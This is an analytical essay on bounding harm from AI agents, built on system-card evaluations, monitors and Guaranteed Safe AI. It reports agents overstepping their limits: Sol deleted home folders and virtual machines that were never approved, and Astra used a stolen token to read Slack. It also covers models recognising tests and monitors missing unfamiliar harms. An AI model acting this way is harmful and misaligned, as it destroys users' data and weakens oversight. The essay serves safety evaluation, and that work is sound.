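The testers create a conflict that may seldom arise in ordinary use, so these scores don't measure how often data would be lost there. If such a conflict came up in one real run out of 1,000, and Sol overwrote data as often as it did in the test, it would do so in about 0.017% of all runs. If the conflict came up in one run out of 20, the figure would be 0.85%. The score also depends on how hard the testers make the task. When GPT-5.5 had to undo its own edits but not the user's after a long session, it preserved the user's work in only 57% of cases.

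The scores are still useful for comparing models and finding weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers a later model and different adversarial tests in workplace software such as email and project management. The tasks have ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, but each can be completed safely. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra in 0.0%. When the models also had a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rate was 0.0% for both.

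If a measured rate of 0.0% came from 600 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.5%, even on these tasks. OpenAI similarly notes of its tests of whether models obey restrictions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

Small changes to a test can matter more than the number of runs. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity tasks and recorded whether it attacked software suppliers outside the scope of the task. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound for the second result is about 1.25%, but the attack rate under the first set of instructions was about 12%, almost ten times that bound.

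### Replaying recorded work

To get closer to real use, OpenAI resamples recorded work. For coding agents, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take a recorded session from OpenAI's own staff and keep everything before the last turn.
2. Let the new model produce the last turn. A turn can include many tool calls.
3. Have another language model simulate the tools' responses, using a copy of the code and records of earlier tool calls, so that nothing happens to real systems.
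4. Have a monitor, also a language model, rate any misaligned behaviour in the turn from 0 to 4.

Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. This includes deleting cloud data without approval, disabling monitoring, and uploading passwords to unapproved services. Severity 4 means behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

The rates are therefore per turn, and they cover more than data loss. OpenAI's April card gives a severity-3 rate of 0.01% for both GPT-5.5 and its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking. The July card shows the corresponding rates only in a chart, but OpenAI states in the text that Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and that monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size.

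Published accounts of that chart disagree. Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* puts the rate of destructive behaviour at 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives the longest bar as 0.00251, or about one coding task in 400. Both could be right if they refer to different kinds of behaviour, but the card's text confirms neither. Vaughan also concludes that someone who triggers thousands of agent actions a day will almost inevitably see a destructive one within a week. This treats a rate per turn as a rate per action, which overstates the risk if a typical turn contains many actions.

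The September card gives actual counts. Astra and Sol each produced a new last turn for the same 54,218 tasks:

| Model | Flags at severity 3 or higher | Rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73 | 0.135% | 0.164% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 0.063% | 0.083% |

The upper bounds were calculated from OpenAI's counts using the Clopper–Pearson method. If the flags are independent, the difference between the models is too large to be chance. But Astra's upper bound is 83 times a threshold of 0.001%, and even a test of this size with no flags would have given an upper bound of about 0.0055%. If the rate of 0.063% applied independently to every turn, a 20-turn session would have about a 1.2% chance of containing such an action.

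Most of these actions may not involve losing data. None of the four examples OpenAI describes from Astra's flagged turns is a deletion. In one, Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Sol, however, did delete things during OpenAI's internal use. A user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped their active processes and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might be gone.

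The rates in the April and September cards aren't comparable. For the later test, OpenAI raised the number of misbehaviour categories from 6 to 11 and used only tasks with at least one tool call. The higher figures for the newer models may come partly from those changes.

### What replaying assumes

The replayed sessions have to resemble the new model's future work. OpenAI's staff use agents differently from how its customers do, and OpenAI describes the results as a signal about internal risk, not a direct measure of safety in outside use. The earlier turns also come mostly from other models. A more persistent agent might reach situations that its predecessors never would have, and a test that replaces only the last turn can't capture this.

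The simulation has to be realistic enough to predict how the agent behaves in real use. OpenAI showed a language model original sessions paired with their simulated replays and asked it to pick the real one. For Astra, the model picked the replay 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also compared simulated and real rates of misaligned behaviour in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and some of the errors were too large to be noise.

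This check of the simulation is weakest for rare behaviour, which matters most when δ is small. With 20 cases in the real data and 20 in an equally large simulation, chance alone could make the two rates differ by a factor of about 1.7. With two cases in each, the factor is about 5.

The agent must also behave as it would outside a test. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Excluding cases where either model showed this awareness barely changed Astra's advantage over Sol, but a model could recognise a test without writing that down. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, found signs of awareness in half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting. Because of this awareness and the limited time for testing, it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its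 tests weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

Finally, the monitor has to recognise the harm. In April, OpenAI tested its monitor on 21 real sessions that people had rated as severity 3. The monitor classified each session ten times and gave the right level or higher 97.6% of the time. With only 21 sessions, even a monitor that caught all of them could have a true detection rate as low as 87%, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. To imitate an unfamiliar kind of harm, OpenAI removed a category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, and the monitor then rated fewer than half of the severity-3 cases at that level. If it missed half of Astra's severity-3 actions and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be about 0.125% instead of 0.063%.

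### The file deletions after release

Within days of GPT-5.6's release in July, users reported that Sol had deleted their data. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes three cases. Matt Shumer, a technology investor, lost almost all the files on his Mac. Bruno Lemos, a developer, said destructive tests run by Sol had cleared the tables of a live database. A third user, Joey Kudish, recovered his data from backups.

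Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, explained the most common cause in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). On Mac and Linux, the variable $HOME holds the location of the user's home folder. Sol tried to point it at a temporary folder, made a mistake and deleted the real home folder. This usually happened when users had given the agent full access, without a sandbox (which confines its changes to certain folders) or automatic review of risky commands. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* adds that in Shumer's case, a second agent assigned to review the work reportedly ran the deletion command.

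OpenAI had already warned in a June preview card that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. The test results showed this general tendency but didn't predict this particular mistake.

The reports neither confirm nor contradict the simulated rates, because they don't establish a failure rate. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI called the deletions extremely rare and put them at "a handful", but didn't say how many runs there were. Five deletions would be a rate of one in two million if there were ten million runs, but one in 10,000 if there were 50,000. Some users may also have lost files without reporting it.

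They do show why a single average over all users can mislead. If 5% of runs use full access and all the deletions happen in those runs, the failure rate for full-access runs is 20 times the average. A developer could avoid this by testing each permission setting separately and giving each its own bound. Running in a sandbox should make the $HOME mistake harmless, because the agent can't write to the rest of the home folder.

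Automatic review is less dependable than a sandbox. Vaughan describes a report from April in which an agent decided it had finished rewriting a program in another language and issued a command to delete the whole project. The automatic reviewer approved the command. It could not have judged whether the command was safe without knowing whether the rewrite was complete.

### Keeping the evidence current

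A test result applies only to the tested version of the agent, including its instructions, tools and reviewer. Vaughan reports that OpenAI had to reverse a July update to Codex because the update had changed the automatic reviewer's instructions and behaviour. Such an update can change the failure rate even if the underlying model stays the same.

New models are also released often. OpenAI published its cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra 56 days apart. A company that could test 10,000 runs a day would need 30 days to complete 300,000, which is more than half of that interval. It could reduce the delay by first using the new version for work where mistakes are easy to fix.

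A company can also collect evidence during normal work by holding every destructive command until a person approves it. Each harmful command that the person rejects counts as a failure but does no damage. The runs come from the company's own tasks, so there is no doubt about whether the test resembles real use. The count is reliable only if the person notices the harmful commands and the agent would propose the same commands without a person checking them.

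A company with 1,000 runs a year would need 300 years to collect 300,000 this way. It has to either rely on evidence from other users, whose systems may differ from its own, or remove the agent's permission to delete important data. A permission check should return the same result every time, so a few attempts with each credential are enough to test it.

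## Judging whether a bound means anything in an open-ended task

A few attempts with each credential can show whether an agent is able to delete a database. No short list of attempts covers a request such as "organise our product launch". Suppose a small software company gives this job to an agent that can send email, post on the company's accounts, edit its website, read its customer list and spend money on a card. To bound the harm, somebody at the company has to write down C, L and δ. A first attempt, with invented figures, might be:

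- C is the total cost in dollars of four harms: overspending, announcing the wrong date, revealing the price early, and emailing customers who have opted out.
- L is $20,000, which the company could absorb once.
- δ is 0.1%, because the company plans ten launches and wants at most a 1% chance of exceeding the limit in any of them.

The planner then finds a plan with a calculated P(C > L) of 0.06%, which passes.

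### Harms that nobody listed

Suppose the plan includes a 30% discount for new customers, and contracts with the company's largest existing customers entitle them to any lower price it offers. The company then owes those customers $400,000 in refunds. Refunds aren't among the four harms, so the planner would report the same 0.06% however likely they were.

Adding refunds to the list fixes only this case. The Bayesian harm bound doesn't solve the general problem either, because it holds only if the theories the agent considers include the true one.

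The company can at least estimate how incomplete its list is. If 8 of the 40 mishaps in its records were each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next mishap will be of a new kind is roughly 8/40, or 20%. I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The estimate is reliable only if future mishaps resemble past ones, and it doesn't measure how much damage a new kind would do.

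Limiting what the agent can do is a better remedy than listing what might go wrong. A $5,000 limit on the agent's card caps its card spending, whatever the reason. Email has no equivalent limit. One sentence can commit the company to a discount, so a person would have to approve any message that mentions a price.

### Consequences without an end date

The company also has to decide how long after an action to keep counting the losses it causes. A careless post might cause no losses in the first week but drive away a major customer a year later.

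MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, follow such consequences to the extreme. Their target is non-consequentialist ethics, the family of views on which some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the best results. The argument goes as follows:

1. Almost anything a person does slightly changes the timing of other people's days. A drive to the supermarket delays other drivers, and a delay of milliseconds can change which of some 200 million sperm fertilises an egg. The drive may therefore cause a different person to be born.
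2. That person affects others, including later conceptions, so the number of changed lives keeps growing.
3. Some of these people will be in fatal accidents that would not otherwise have happened. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about 3 in 1,000 accidents are fatal. Other fatal accidents will not happen because of the drive, and nobody can foresee which effect will be larger.
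4. On standard non-consequentialist views, the reason against harming someone is stronger than the reason to provide an equal benefit, so the lives saved don't make up for the deaths.
5. A person who stays at home merely allows whatever harm follows, which these views treat as less serious than causing it. Everyone should therefore do as little as possible.

To support the fourth step, MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a pair of enchanted dice. A roll below the average saves a life, any other roll kills someone, and the person who rolls gets a dollar. Most non-consequentialists would say that nobody should roll. MacAskill and Mogensen find the general conclusion absurd, and they prefer to avoid it by accepting a demanding duty to improve the very long-term future.

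A chance constraint has the same asymmetry, because C counts harms but not benefits. A launch that brings 500 people across a city disturbs more traffic than a trip to the supermarket. With no end date, P(C > L) would approach 100% for any plan that does anything.

Subtracting the harm a plan prevents solves the problem for a bound on average harm, but not for a bound on the probability of harm. Suppose a launch eventually causes about 1,000 accidents and prevents about 1,000 others, with both numbers varying by chance. The average net harm is zero, but the launch still has an almost one-half chance of causing more accidents than it prevents.

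Another reply is that such remote effects don't count as harm the agent causes. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism*, a forum post, defends a narrower notion of causing, on which a schoolteacher doesn't cause the births of her pupils' children. MacAskill and Mogensen reject a related objection, that people do no harm when the harm comes about through someone else's voluntary act. That rule would excuse too much in the launch agent's case. If the agent sent the price to a journalist who chose to publish it, the leak wouldn't count as harm the agent caused.

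The company could count any harm that a competent event manager would have foreseen and that appears within 90 days. This cut-off is a convention, so the company has to state it alongside the bound. It also gives the planner an incentive to move costs past day 90, for example by signing a three-year contract whose payments start on day 91. The company should therefore count the full cost of a commitment on the day the agent makes it.

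### When no plan passes

Suppose retailers have already ordered stock and could claim $50,000 if the launch doesn't happen. The company compares three options:

| Option | Chance of losing over $20,000 |
|---|---|
| Public event | 0.8% |
| Online event | 0.3% |
| No launch | 2% |

None of them meets a δ of 0.1%. If C covered only changes the agent makes, doing nothing would always pass, but then the planner would ignore the retailers' claims.

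One solution is to limit the extra risk compared with doing nothing. Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme on safety guarantees, gives a requirement of this form as an example in *Safeguarded AI* (2026). Both events would meet it because they are less risky than having no launch. But a plan with a 2.1% chance of a large loss would also pass, since it adds only 0.1 percentage points to the 2% risk of doing nothing. The rule therefore allows riskier plans when the consequences of doing nothing are worse.

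It seems safer to keep the absolute limit and have the planner report that no option meets it, along with the lowest risk it found. A manager can then decide whether 0.3% is acceptable for this launch.

### Splitting a task to renew the allowance

The limit also depends on what counts as one task. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this problem for ethics in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. He may intend to kill them, or he may be innocent and unaware of the danger. Someone who thinks killing the innocent is always wrong needs a rule for such cases, and one option is to allow the shot if the chance that he is innocent is low enough.

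Suppose the threshold for the chance of shooting an innocent person is 5%. Two skiers are each about to kill a different group, and each has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. The rule allows shooting either skier but forbids shooting both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%. Jackson and Smith conclude that absolutist theories have no satisfactory way to handle uncertainty.

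Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that moral constraints protect individual people. Neither skier faces more than a 4% chance of dying while innocent, and the two skiers together are not a further person whom the two shots would wrong. On this view both shots are permissible.

This reply works better for some of the launch's risks than for others. Suppose the agent emails 2,000 customers, and each email has an independent 0.05% chance of exposing that customer's data. Each customer can complain only about a 0.05% risk, but the company has to pay for every exposure. The chance of at least one is 63%, so a limit on the company's losses has to cover all the emails together.

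Similar trouble arises when a planner ignores unlikely outcomes. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that such a planner's decisions depend on how the world is described. If the model contains a 0.2% chance that a journalist reveals the price early, a planner that ignores anything below 0.05% considers it. If the model instead lists 20 journalists with a 0.01% chance each, the planner ignores them all. A chance constraint on total cost avoids this, because the planner adds up the probabilities of the outcomes before comparing the sum with δ.

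But that constraint still applies to one run, and an agent that can create subtasks can change what counts as a run. If it splits the launch into 200 subtasks and each gets its own δ of 0.1%, the chance that at least one exceeds its limit can reach 18%, even if the subtasks are independent. Ten subtasks could also lose $15,000 each, for a total of $150,000, without any of them exceeding the $20,000 cost limit. A search for the highest-scoring plan will favour many small tasks if each comes with a fresh allowance, even without any deception by the agent.

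To prevent this, the company can set a single company-wide risk budget for a fixed period, for example one covering all agent activity in a quarter. Every subtask and every further agent then draws on the same budget. Someone still has to choose the period and whose activity to include, but the agent can no longer make those choices.

### Launches unlike the earlier ones

Even a complete list and a fixed budget depend on estimates from past launches. Plaut argues that an agent in a general setting will inevitably meet situations that differ from its training (distribution shift). Training on everything is impossible, partly because the world keeps changing. Better generalisation can't solve the problem either, because the training data may not determine the right answer. If a coffee-making robot has only worked on a clear counter, its data are equally compatible with a vase being valuable,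 worthless or something to get rid of.

He illustrates this with CoinRun, a video game where an agent must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the testers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right wall. It had learned to reach the wall rather than the coin, and no result from training could have revealed the difference.

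Suppose the agent exceeds its limit in 0.01% of familiar launches, but 2% of launches involve something new, such as a product recall on the same day. If the company knows nothing about the new cases, it can only say that the overall risk is at most about 2%. To bring that bound below 0.1%, the agent would have to recognise at least 95.5% of the new cases and hand them over safely.

Asking for help is the natural remedy, but recognising when to ask is difficult. In the CoinRun tests that Plaut describes, two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asks when its preferred action has a low probability. In the other, it asks with a fixed probability at every step. Several more elaborate detectors did no better than asking at random. The fixed-probability method works because a level that takes a long time has probably gone wrong, and running to the wrong place in CoinRun does no harm. An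 agent sending the wrong price to customers can do a lot of damage before such a method makes it ask.

### Copies that make the same mistake

The company might add a second agent to review every message. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that such redundancy helps when failures are independent, and gives the example of a self-driving car that detects objects with cameras, radar and lasers.

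If the writer and the reviewer each miss 1% of harmful messages independently, only 0.01% get past both. But two copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to miss many of the same messages. If half of each copy's misses are shared by every copy, about 0.5% of harmful messages get through, 50 times as many. Adding eight more copies would barely help, because they would all still miss that 0.5%. Plaut makes the same objection to AI supervisors in general, since they can also generalise wrongly.

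Models from different developers may share fewer errors, although they are probably trained on much of the same text. The company can measure the overlap by giving both agents the same harmful messages and counting how many get past both. It can also add a different kind of check, such as software that blocks any message containing a price. This check also fails sometimes, but for reasons that have little to do with how a language model processes a sentence.

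### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a framework for producing bounds that could withstand these difficulties. They argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system. OpenAI, for example, evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Their alternative, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
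- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of a violation, that others can check.

The verifier can check each output before it takes effect, so nobody has to understand the network that produced it. Its result holds relative to the world model, which should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and be conservative where possible.

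Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from level 0, which has no explicit model, to level 5, where the guarantee holds in every possible world. They grade safety specifications from level 0 to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. With current tools, the launch company would probably have a level 1 world model, a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. Its safety specification would be level 2, a set of rules in ordinary language that another AI system interprets.

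People are the hardest part of the launch to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of actions each person might take, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the plan to be safe for every action in the set. The company could assume that a journalist may at any time publish anything she receives. The only way to guarantee that the press doesn't get the price early from the agent is then for the agent not to send it. This guarantee is strong and doesn't require predicting what journalists will do, but it rules out press previews.

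To the objection that the world is too complex to model, they reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a plan that it proves safe is actually safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a launch with 200 steps and an ε of 0.01%, this is 98%. The remaining 2% is 20 times the company's δ of 0.1%, even though the proof itself is perfect. To meet that δ, ε would have to be about one in 200,000, and the company has no obvious way to show that it is that small.

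They also argue that an AI system that could carry out complicated dangerous plans would need an accurate understanding of the world, so accurate models must be possible. That may be true, but people might not be able to extract and check a model inside an AI system.

### The critics

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the Perseverance Mars lander's software, which guaranteed that certain bugs wouldn't cause a failure but didn't guarantee a successful landing. He cites figures that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

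He also doubts that anyone could prove a DNA sequence harmless, since this would require simulating its effects on a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. A commenter on his essay calls this a straw man, because the proposals include narrower checks. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, says that a DNA synthesiser would only need to refuse sequences that aren't on an approved list. The launch company could do the same by letting the agent send only approved texts to approved addresses. That makes a bound much easier to establish, but mostly because the agent is no longer doing an open-ended task.

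In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the framework only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather work out directly what could go wrong.

Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. She also recommends monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a trusted backup if events stop matching the model. One commenter asks how anyone would build a model of human psychology cautious enough that an AI system couldn't exploit it. The journalist example suggests an answer for a narrow rule about what leaves the company, but not for a rule such as "don't mislead customers", which depends on what customers come to believe.

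### What the Safeguarded AI programme has shown

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the largest test of these ideas. ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would assess and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with guarantees like those in nuclear power and passenger aviation. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, success would depend on showing that the gatekeeper worked in a safety-critical domain.

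The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then its director, explained that he had stopped an £18 million competition to develop specialised machine learning because general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later cancelled the next round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. In a thesis of May 2026, Ammann wrote that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

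ARIA's reasons for these decisions concern the speed of AI progress and the prospects for agreement, so the decisions aren't evidence that the mathematics failed. But neither the thesis nor the programme page reports a gatekeeper that bounds the harm from a general-purpose agent. The best evidence in the thesis comes from an earlier American military programme, in which formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real systems such as a helicopter. Software has exact rules, so a world model of it is far easier to build than one of customers and journalists. The British programme runs until the end of 2027, and its cybersecurity projects may show how far AI can reduce the work of formal verification.

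Ammann accepts part of Hatfield-Dodds's point. She writes that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully.

### A checklist for a claimed bound

Suppose a vendor offers the company a launch agent with "less than a 0.1% chance of causing a loss over $20,000". The company should ask:

1. Which harms does the figure include? The vendor should provide the list and the prices, and say whether refunds, injuries and losses to customers are on it. It should also say whether the agent's permissions limit any harms that aren't listed.
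2. Over what period, and for which activity? The figure could apply to one message, one subtask or the whole launch. The vendor should say when it stops counting costs and whether all subtasks and copies share one allowance.
3. Under which model? If the figure assumes that failures are independent or that a simulator is accurate, the company should ask how much it rises when those assumptions are wrong.
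4. How did the vendor test it? A δ of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean, independent runs to support at 95% confidence. If they were simulated launches, the company should ask how well the simulator predicted real ones, and whether the tests used the same model, tools and permissions that it will use.
5. What happens outside the model? The vendor should show how the agent detects an unfamiliar situation, how often it misses one, and what it does next. For a launch, a safe response might be to stop sending messages, keep existing bookings and call a named person. The company should test that response too, because stopping on the morning of the launch could itself cost more than $20,000.
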